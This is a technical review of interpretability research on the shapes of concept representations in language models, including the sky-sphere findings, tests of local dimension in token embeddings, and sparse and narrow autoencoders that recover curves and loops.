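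Sarfati and colleagues' steering results show how closely the two coordinates depend on each other. When they moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point had the right mean but far too large a spread. Following the curve kept the spread near 100. The spread also widened without steering when the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700. The predicted mean moved quickly, but the spread took about 300 tokens to recover. They also report that adding the two curves together does not reproduce the sheet for all combinations of μ and σ. The product of two lines describes the family's topology but not how the sheet bends.

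### One country and the whole globe

The Earth's surface is a sphere, but a map of one country is a patch with an edge. Modell fitted a sheet to Llama 2 7B's activations for the names of 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The sheet bends through many dimensions, and after a rotation, many of its coordinates each respond mainly to places in a single state.

The edge of this sheet has several causes. The coasts are physical limits, the borders with Canada and Mexico are conventions, and the dataset stops at those borders because it contains only American places. Adding Canadian towns should therefore extend the sheet north, but there are hardly any places to add in the Atlantic.

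A network could represent places around the world as a flat map or as a globe. A flat map has a left and a right edge, usually in the Pacific. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees of longitude apart, but a map with its edges at 180 degrees puts them 350 degrees apart. According to the forum post *There is a globe in your LLM*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to read longitude and latitude from Llama 2's activations for landmarks. The post's own probes instead predict x, y and z coordinates, and recover a globe.

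Both kinds of probe can succeed on the same activations, since each recovers the coordinates it was trained to predict and few landmarks are near the seam. The empty Pacific, which already weakened Tiblias and colleagues' result for cities, also gives the family of known places a boundary, because a sphere with a patch missing can be flattened into a disc.

### The night sky

The sky has named stars and constellations in every direction, with no empty region like the Earth's oceans, so it is the best candidate for a closed surface in a language model. Astronomers treat the sky as a sphere around the Earth and give each object a right ascension, which loops like longitude, and a declination, which runs from pole to pole like latitude.

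Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for this sphere in seven openly available models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates. To predict each object's position, they fitted a linear map from the leading principal components to positions on the sphere, using only the other 187 objects.

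The predictions worked in six of the seven models. At best, they accounted for 65 to 85% of the variance in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would typically miss by 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The information was also prominent, since eight principal components were enough to recover it.

The researchers then tested whether the activations form a flat chart, which would have an edge where right ascension jumps from 360 degrees to 0. They modelled the squared distance between two objects' activations as a weighted sum of squared differences in five coordinates: the sphere's x, y and z, and the chart's right ascension and declination. Declination is almost the same as one of the sphere's coordinates, so the method can't separate those two, and the test depends on right ascension. Its weight was zero or negative,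 so the activations show no sign of the chart's edge, at least in these eight components.

Successful prediction also supports the absence of an edge for a more general reason. If a map can recover an object's position from its activation, two positions can't share an activation. If the activation also changes continuously with position, the theorem about compact families applies, and the set of activations has the topology of a sphere. The experiment gives good evidence that position can be recovered, within its margin of error, but it doesn't test continuity.

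There are other reasons for caution. With general prompts, such as "X was named after", the signal in the first eight components almost disappeared. When asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason first, the models located most of the stars and other non-constellation objects to within 1 degree, far more accurately than the sphere allows. These models included gpt-oss-120b, the only one in which the sphere was hard to find. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not change any activations during a run, so it is unclear what the models use the sphere for, if anything.

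### Bending the sphere without opening it

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026) extended Karkada and colleagues' theory of word co-occurrence from loops to spheres and other symmetric families. If the co-occurrence of two sky objects depends only on the angle between them, the coordinates of their word embeddings are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. Each degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 of them, and higher degrees vary more rapidly across the sky. Up to scale, the three of degree 1 are x, y and z, and the five of degree 2 are xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1.

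For an object at position p, the embedding is

Φ(p) = [√c₁ Y₁(p), √c₂ Y₂(p), √c₃ Y₃(p), …],

where Y_ℓ(p) lists the harmonics of degree ℓ, and c_ℓ measures how strongly that degree is present in the co-occurrences. The degree-1 part on its own is a round sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released and found higher degrees too. In Mistral Large 2, the leading components were mostly of degree 1, followed by a group of degree 2 and then degree 3. They therefore argue that the representation is not a sphere but a set of spherical harmonics.

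This corrects the geometry but leaves the topology the same. Every harmonic is continuous, so Φ is continuous. As long as c₁ is above zero, the degree-1 part alone differs between any two positions, so Φ is also one-to-one. Because the sphere is compact, these two properties ensure that its image under Φ has the same topology. The higher degrees bend the surface into more dimensions, much as the shorter waves bend the circle of months into a saddle, but they don't tear it or give it an edge.

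The bending can still be severe. Let a₁ and a₂ be the squared radii of the degree-1 and degree-2 parts, and ignore higher degrees. The squared distance between two objects at an angle θ is then

2a₁(1 − cos θ) + 3a₂(1 − cos² θ).

This is 2a₁ + 3a₂ for objects 90 degrees apart and 4a₁ for objects on opposite sides of the sky. If a₂ is more than two thirds of a₁, opposite objects are closer together than objects at right angles. They coincide only if a₁ is zero. Every pair of opposite points would then merge, because the degree-2 harmonics have the same values at both, and the result would be a different closed surface, the projective plane.

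Storan and colleagues measured how much of the pattern of similarities between activations depends only on the angle between objects:

| Model | Share explained by angle | Harmonics in order of degree? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | Yes |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | No |

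Five of the seven models show the predicted order, but even in those five, angle explains only about half of the pattern. Some of the rest comes from a direction that separates stars from constellations. If that separation is complete, the activations would lie on two displaced copies of the sphere, neither of which would have an edge.

The theory strictly covers word embeddings, so Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in word counts. From 24 old astronomy books, they kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with closeness in the sky. These contained 131,000 tokens and 39 objects with enough mentions. They rotated the resulting embedding to fit the true sky and computed the cosine of the angle between each object's predicted and actual direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The mean was 0.55 and the median 0.68, compared with a mean of 0.22 when they shuffled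 the objects. For Mistral Large 2, the mean was 0.92.

The books are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose books whose co-occurrences correlate with the cosine of the angle between objects, which is the similarity that a degree-1 sphere produces. The degree-2 pattern is a fairer test, since the selection did not target it directly. On that pattern the books scored 0.39 against 0.27 for shuffled objects, only just beyond the range of chance. A 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia had no detectable correlation. The books do show that guides to the sky can contain the necessary statistics. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the model, and its training data could plausibly include that much.

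### The gaps between the stars

The closed surface in these studies is the sphere of possible directions, but the activations come from 188 names. If 188 objects were spread evenly over the sky, they would be about 16 degrees apart, which is similar to the error in the predicted positions. As with the weekdays, the data are therefore compatible with both a continuous surface and separate states, in this case 188 of them arranged on a sphere. The harmonics don't distinguish between the two either, because they have values at separate points as well as on a whole sphere.

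The 88 official constellations cover the entire sky, but they don't fill the gaps, because a constellation's name stays the same throughout its region and changes abruptly at the border. Berdnikov and Liokumovich gave each constellation a single position at its centre, so it adds one point to the sample rather than an area.

Text can describe a direction in the sky that has no name, by its coordinates or with a phrase such as "halfway between Sirius and Procyon". Researchers could give a model many such descriptions along a path through the sky and record the activations at the end of each one. If the model represented the sky as a continuous sphere, the activations would move steadily along the path. If they instead stayed near one named object and then jumped to the next, the model would have a well-organised set of separate objects, but not a closed surface.

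## Does the set of activations have the same dimension everywhere?

A sphere is two-dimensional at every point. If a thread stuck out of it, or if part of it thickened into a solid, it would no longer be a surface. Sets of activations could have both kinds of irregularity, and researchers can look for them by counting each point's neighbours.

### Dimension as a rate of growth

For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance r from one of them doubles the number of points within that distance. On a surface, doubling r multiplies the number by 4, and in a solid by 8. In d dimensions, the number N(r) grows as

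N(r) ≈ C · rᵈ, so log N(r) ≈ log C + d · log r.

The slope of log N(r) plotted against log r is therefore an estimate of the local dimension.

A smooth edge hardly affects the slope. At a point on the edge, half the neighbours are missing at every distance, which lowers the whole plot by log 2 without changing its slope. For a point a short distance t from the end of a line, N(r) is proportional to 2r up to r = t and to r + t after that, so the slope drops from 1 to 0.5 and then rises back towards 1. The dip is smaller near a flat edge in higher dimensions.

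A larger change needs another explanation, such as two edges close together. For example, a long strip has a slope near 2 at distances well below its width and near 1 at distances well above it, where the width is negligible.

Scatter has the same effect as width. Suppose the activations for temperatures follow a curve, and the rest of the sentence scatters them around it in ten other directions. The slope will be about 11 at distances smaller than the scatter, about 1 at larger distances, and 0 once r is large enough to include the whole curve. Only the middle range gives the dimension of the concept.

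### A test on token embeddings

Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested two hypotheses about token embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. They looked for changes of slope at a smaller and a larger radius around every token in four models.

The manifold hypothesis is that the embeddings near the token lie on a manifold without boundary that doesn't curve too sharply. If that is true, the slope should be constant, so any significant change in slope is evidence against the hypothesis.

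The fibre-bundle hypothesis also allows a boundary and different dimensions at short and long distances. In the strip, for example, the long direction is the base S, and the short segment across the strip at each point of S is a fibre. Formally, a smooth map takes the whole set T onto S, and the map's matrix of derivatives has rank dim S everywhere.

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a compact T with reach τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single closest point on the set. For a circle, it is the radius. Around each point of T there is then a radius ρ below τ such that the volume V(r) of the part of T within a distance r satisfies

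V(r) = O(r^dim T) for r ≤ ρ,

V(r) = V(ρ) + O((r − ρ)^dim S) for r ≥ ρ,

where O(…) means growth at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. As r increases, the slope can fall from dim T to dim S, but it shouldn't rise, apart from the small recovery near an edge. A rise would occur where a thread meets a sheet, for example. Around a token on the thread, the slope is 1 until r reaches the sheet, and then it increases towards 2. A significant rise therefore rejects the fibre-bundle hypothesis as well.

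| | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
| Manifold rejections | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Fibre-bundle rejections, smaller radius | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fibre-bundle rejections, larger radius | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dimension quartiles, smaller radius | 20, 389, 531 | 4,096 for all three | 9, 48, 220 | 2, 108, 235 |
| Dimension quartiles, larger radius | 8, 14, 32 | 8, 11, 14 | 5, 6, 9 | 2, 5, 145 |

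Most of these results don't exclude a manifold with edges. The tests reject the manifold hypothesis for 195 tokens, but reject the fibre-bundle hypothesis for only 23 of them. The other 172 could lie on something like the strip.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that the irregularities come partly from words with several meanings, which might sit where two regions of the embeddings meet. The 23 include "affect", "monitor" and "wins", each of which can be a noun or a verb, but also "laughable" and "Malaysian", which are not obviously ambiguous.

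### How many rejections are real?

Robinson and colleagues rejected a hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.001. If every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis, a test at this level would reject about 50 tokens in GPT-2, 32 in Llemma, 32 in Mistral and 50 in Pythia by chance. They actually rejected 68, 33, 40 and 54, respectively.

The paper states that its p-values account for multiple testing but doesn't name the method. If the p-values listed for individual tokens include a suitable correction, nearly all the rejections should be real. If they don't, most of the rejections could be false positives, which is a serious possibility because the number of rejections is close to what chance would produce.

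A few rejections are convincing even after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With a 5% chance of any false alarm in each model, the tests would still reject the manifold hypothesis at seven tokens: two in GPT-2 ("Xan" and "chemist"), three in Llemma and one in each of the others. They would reject the fibre-bundle hypothesis only at "Xan". One correct rejection is enough to show that a model's embeddings don't satisfy the hypothesis everywhere, but seven out of about 165,000 tokens don't show that irregularities are common.

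High curvature is another possible explanation. The theorem holds only for distances below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. A wire coiled tightly into a spring is a smooth one-dimensional manifold, but once r exceeds the gap between turns, neighbouring turns fall within range and the slope rises from 1 towards 2. A rejection means that the embeddings are irregular or that they curve more sharply than the test assumed. Robinson and colleagues point this out and argue that sharp curvature would make a model unstable too. The difference matters for closure because a tightly coiled loop is still a closed curve.

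Failing to reject the hypothesis that a token's neighbourhood is a manifold is not evidence that it is one, because a neighbourhood with noisy counts can pass the test as easily as a smooth one. For example, the token "#" in GPT-2 showed no significant change of slope, and its estimated dimension is about 53, but Robinson and colleagues don't conclude that its neighbourhood is a manifold.

### Do the estimates themselves vary too much?

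Robinson and colleagues also make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on p-values. In GPT-2, at the smaller radius, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and a quarter have 531 or more. The dimension of a connected manifold can't vary like this, though separate pieces could each have their own dimension.

The high estimates are fragile, however, because they depend on tiny differences between nearly equal distances. At a slope of 389, increasing the radius by only 2% would raise the count from 10 neighbours to all 50,257 tokens. For Llemma, all three quartiles at the smaller radius equal 4,096, the number of coordinates in each vector, which looks more like a ceiling in the method than a measurement.

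*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), an earlier study of three of these models, fitted a single slope to each token over a middle range of distances. Its median dimension for Llemma's tokens without digits was 10.5, close to the 11 that the later paper found at the larger radius. The typical local dimension in Llemma is thus about 11 or 4,096, depending on the distances used.

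*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) proposes, in its title, another source of error. The squared distance between two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so a token with a very short vector can be closer to most tokens than they are to one another. A group of such tokens would appear in many neighbourhoods and distort the counts.

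In the 2024 study, the 1,694 GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, compared with 498 for the rest, and they formed a small number of connected pieces. The exact value of 498 is doubtful for the same reason as 389, but a difference this large suggests that number tokens form a region with far fewer dimensions than the rest of the vocabulary.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet concluded that the embeddings form a stratified manifold, a set of manifolds of different dimensions that fit together. Their main evidence was that many of the plots have a "knee", where the slope changes. But a knee where the slope falls also occurs in an ordinary strip. According to the later paper, its tests can't identify what the embeddings form instead of a manifold.

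### Do irregularities persist in later layers?

A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, but researchers have found most of the curves and loops for concept families in later activations. Robinson and colleagues give two mathematical arguments that irregularities in the embeddings persist.

Their simpler argument is that if the set T of token embeddings is not a manifold, then the sets of sequences of w − 1 tokens and of w tokens can't both be manifolds, because the product of a manifold and a non-manifold is never a manifold. This rule has exotic exceptions, such as Bing's dogbone space, but it holds when the irregularity is a change of dimension. Lengthening the context therefore doesn't permanently remove the problem.

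They also prove that a generic transformer, the type of network behind these models, carries the set of sequences into its output without merging or tearing anything, if one collects enough output tokens. The number m has to satisfy

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

where w is the length of the context, d the dimension of a manifold that contains T, and ℓ the number of coordinates in an activation. For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the median d at the smaller radius is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. "Generic" covers almost every possible choice of weights, but training doesn't choose weights at random and could arrive at an exception. The result also concerns whole sequences over the entire vocabulary, so it gives no information about the shape of one concept family at one layer.

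Direct measurements in later layers usually average over all the data. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated one dimension for each layer of six models using TWO-NN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that the second-nearest neighbour is more than x times as far away as the nearest is x⁻ᵈ. The estimate rose in the early layers, peaked at a dimension of about 19 to 22 in every model, and then fell towards the output, although each activation had 768 to 2,048 numbers. A second estimator agreed closely except for the token embeddings, where its values were inflated, which is another reason not to generalise from embeddings to later layers.

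*Less is More* (2025) estimated the local dimension around individual points in language models but compared layers using the average. After fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset), the average local dimension on that dataset fell in every layer, most clearly in the middle and last ones. Local dimension therefore depends on training as well as on the concept. The average could have fallen because local dimension fell everywhere or only in a few regions.

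In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked instead for separate pieces within the set of activations. They recorded 100,000 activations at every layer of nine models, compressed them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a manifold-learning method, and searched for dense clusters. Typically, only 45% of the activations belonged to any cluster. The share was about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones.

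These results are consistent with dense clusters of activations with fewer activations between them. But UMAP finds smooth structure in any data, and it changed the distances between activations considerably, especially in early layers. Specht and colleagues call their clusters manifolds but did not measure their local dimension.

None of these measurements tests whether the dimension varies within a concept family. Testing this would require many sentences about, say, temperature, some with other concepts and some without, and a separate estimate of the dimension for each kind of sentence.

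### Why the dimension should vary

There are good reasons to expect variation anyway, because different inputs involve different concepts. Suppose a network represents temperature and age, each with one dimension, and places on a map, with two. If the three vary independently and their contributions to the activation point in independent directions, their dimensions add:

| Families in the input | Dimension of the set |
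|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 |
| Temperature or age alone | 1 |
| Temperature and age | 2 |
| Place alone | 2 |
| Place with temperature or age | 3 |
| All three | 4 |

All inputs together produce eight sets of activations, one for each combination of families, and these sets do not all have the same dimension. Context adds further dimensions to each set.

Whether the eight sets touch depends on how a concept's contribution disappears. When an input doesn't involve temperature, the temperature family contributes a single point, which we can take to be zero. If temperature has some minimum strength whenever it is present, this point is separate from the curve. If its strength can fade gradually to zero, a line connects each temperature on the curve to this point, and together the lines form a cone.

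Modell and colleagues' account, in which a concept contributes a strength multiplied by a direction, allows such cones. Their shape depends on the set of directions:

| Directions | Shape when the strength runs from zero to a maximum | Manifold? |
|---|---|---|
| Segment, such as temperatures | Slice of a pie | Yes, with an edge |
| Circle, such as hues | Disc | Yes, with an edge |
| Sphere, such as positions in the sky | Solid ball | Yes, with an edge |
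| Seven separate points, such as weekdays | Seven spokes that meet at one point | No |
| Torus, such as two angles | Three-dimensional cone | No, because of its tip |

So even if the directions form a closed surface, the activations form one only if the strength is fixed. Removing the maximum wouldn't change this, because the set would no longer be compact. If a study of the sky sphere always uses the same kind of prompt, the strength stays roughly constant, and the study may miss the rest of the ball.

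### Unions, strata and sums

The simplest way to describe a set whose dimension varies is as a union of separate manifolds, each with its own dimension and possibly its own edges. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) similarly assumes that token embeddings lie near a smooth manifold, or a small union of manifolds, in each small neighbourhood of related meanings. It assumes this rather than a single global manifold partly because of Robinson and colleagues' results.

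A stratified space also allows the pieces to meet. It consists of manifolds called strata, each of which can end only at strata of lower dimension. In the star of seven weekday spokes, the centre and the seven tips are strata of dimension 0, and the open spokes between them have dimension 1. A triangle of beliefs has an interior of dimension 2, three edges of dimension 1 and three corners of dimension 0. Strata of different dimensions don't imply that the local dimension varies. The triangle's local dimension is 2 everywhere, because even at a corner the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r².

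Unions and strata describe the overall set, but they don't explain how concepts combine. For that, Bhalla and colleagues propose an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the families i that are present.

Here mᵢ is a point on the compact manifold Mᵢ that belongs to family i, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. Only a few of the many families are present at a time. An activation can combine a temperature, an age and a place, whereas in a plain union it would belong to one piece. The dimension depends on which families are present, as in the table of eight sets.

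Bhalla and colleagues use the model as an abstraction and don't claim that networks satisfy it. The linear view of concepts is the special case where every Mᵢ is a ray, although rays don't strictly meet the definition because they aren't compact. The map fᵢ only has to be an immersion, so it can't crease the manifold but can make it cross itself. For example, it could map a circle to a figure eight, which isn't a manifold.

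Adding closed families doesn't always give a closed set. Two circles in perpendicular planes add up to a torus, but circles of radius 1 and 2 with the same centre and in the same plane add up to the ring-shaped region between radius 1 and 3, which has two edges. Families are likely to overlap like this in networks that represent more concepts than their dimensions can keep apart, so researchers have to separate one family's contribution from the rest before asking whether it is closed.

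### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for separating contributions, but their features are straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which features can cover a curve:

- In compact capture, a few features span the flat space that contains the curve, and all of them are active along its whole length.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own short stretch and is inactive elsewhere.
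- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches of different lengths, and no small group is enough.

If the temperature curve lies within a three-dimensional space, three features could capture it, with their strengths as coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder would find these features under three conditions. The three features must span exactly this space, the reconstruction must be accurate, and the cosine between any two features in the whole list must be below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions, which gives a limit of 0.2 here. The encoder in an actual sparse autoencoder may do worse.

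On artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best when about four features were active at a time. The manifolds shattered when fewer were active and became diluted when more were.

In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, five types of sparse autoencoder all produced dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction even when there were already many more features than dimensions in the manifolds. Goodfire also found features that each cover only part of the temperature curve, at its cold and hot ends.

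Such features, like the stripes in Dora-VAE, are not evidence of a gap. The number of active features also doesn't measure the local dimension. If one feature is active at the cold end and two are active where their ranges overlap, the curve is one-dimensional in both places.

A single feature can also cover several stretches of a curve. On the curve for years, some features respond to the last digit, so they are active at every tenth year, while others respond to the decade.

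Steering gives better evidence that the temperatures form a continuous line. Bhalla and colleagues divided the temperatures into bins, averaged the activations in each, and moved an activation step by step from one average to the next. The probabilities of words from "freezing" and "chilly" to "hot" and "burning" changed smoothly. The steps between averages are interpolated, so this evidence has the same weakness as Wurgaft and colleagues' steering of the weekdays. But Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19, which left more later layers in which a jump could have developed.

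The shape also seems more stable than the features. Bhalla and colleagues compared different sparse autoencoders and found that individual features matched poorly, but that the autoencoders encoded positions along a given manifold in similar ways. This is a plausible explanation for the unstable features that Miao and colleagues found in their model of 3D shapes.

To recover a whole curve, we therefore have to find the group of features that covers it. Features on the same curve may point in very different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found another for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

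### What a narrow autoencoder can reproduce

A sparse autoencoder has more features than the activation has numbers, whereas a classical autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer. An encoder F turns each input into k numbers, and a decoder G produces a reconstruction from them. Both are continuous, so perfect reconstruction is possible only if the data fit into k-dimensional space without tearing or merging distinct points. A circle therefore can't be reconstructed perfectly from one number, nor a sphere from two.

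Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, explain why such networks nevertheless do well on data of this kind. They prove that for any finite union of disjoint compact manifolds, with or without boundary, whose dimensions are at most k, there is an autoencoder with arbitrarily small error everywhere except on an arbitrarily small part of the data. That part can be chosen to avoid every training point, and removing it doesn't split any of the manifolds. For a circle, the part is a short arc, and the autoencoder flattens the rest into a segment.

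The theorem allows the dimension to vary, so four numbers would be enough for the eight sets of temperatures, ages and places if those sets are compact and don't touch. It covers neither pieces that meet, such as the weekday spokes, nor the fractal sets of beliefs that Modell and colleagues cite. It also shows only that a good autoencoder exists, not that training will find one. Kvalheim and Sontag trained autoencoders with a single number in the middle on two linked circles. In one run the network opened each circle at a single place, but in another the encoded circles ended up in more pieces.

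A second theorem shows that no autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct a closed manifold of dimension k from k numbers. The largest error is always at least the manifold's reach. For a circle of radius 1, this means the reconstruction of some point is at least 1 away from the original. The limit does not apply to manifolds with a boundary. For example, an autoencoder can reconstruct a straight segment perfectly.

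In principle, this gives a test of whether a curve is closed. An autoencoder with one number in the middle must fail to reconstruct part of a closed loop of dates, but need not fail on an open curve of years. A low average error is not evidence against a loop, because the failure may affect only a short arc.

The output has to run all the way back round the circle within the arc, so if the network stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the arc takes up at least about 1/L of the circle. With L = 100, that minimum is 1% of the year, and three or four of the 365 dates would show large errors. With L = 1,000, the arc could fall between two dates, and the calendar would look like an open curve.
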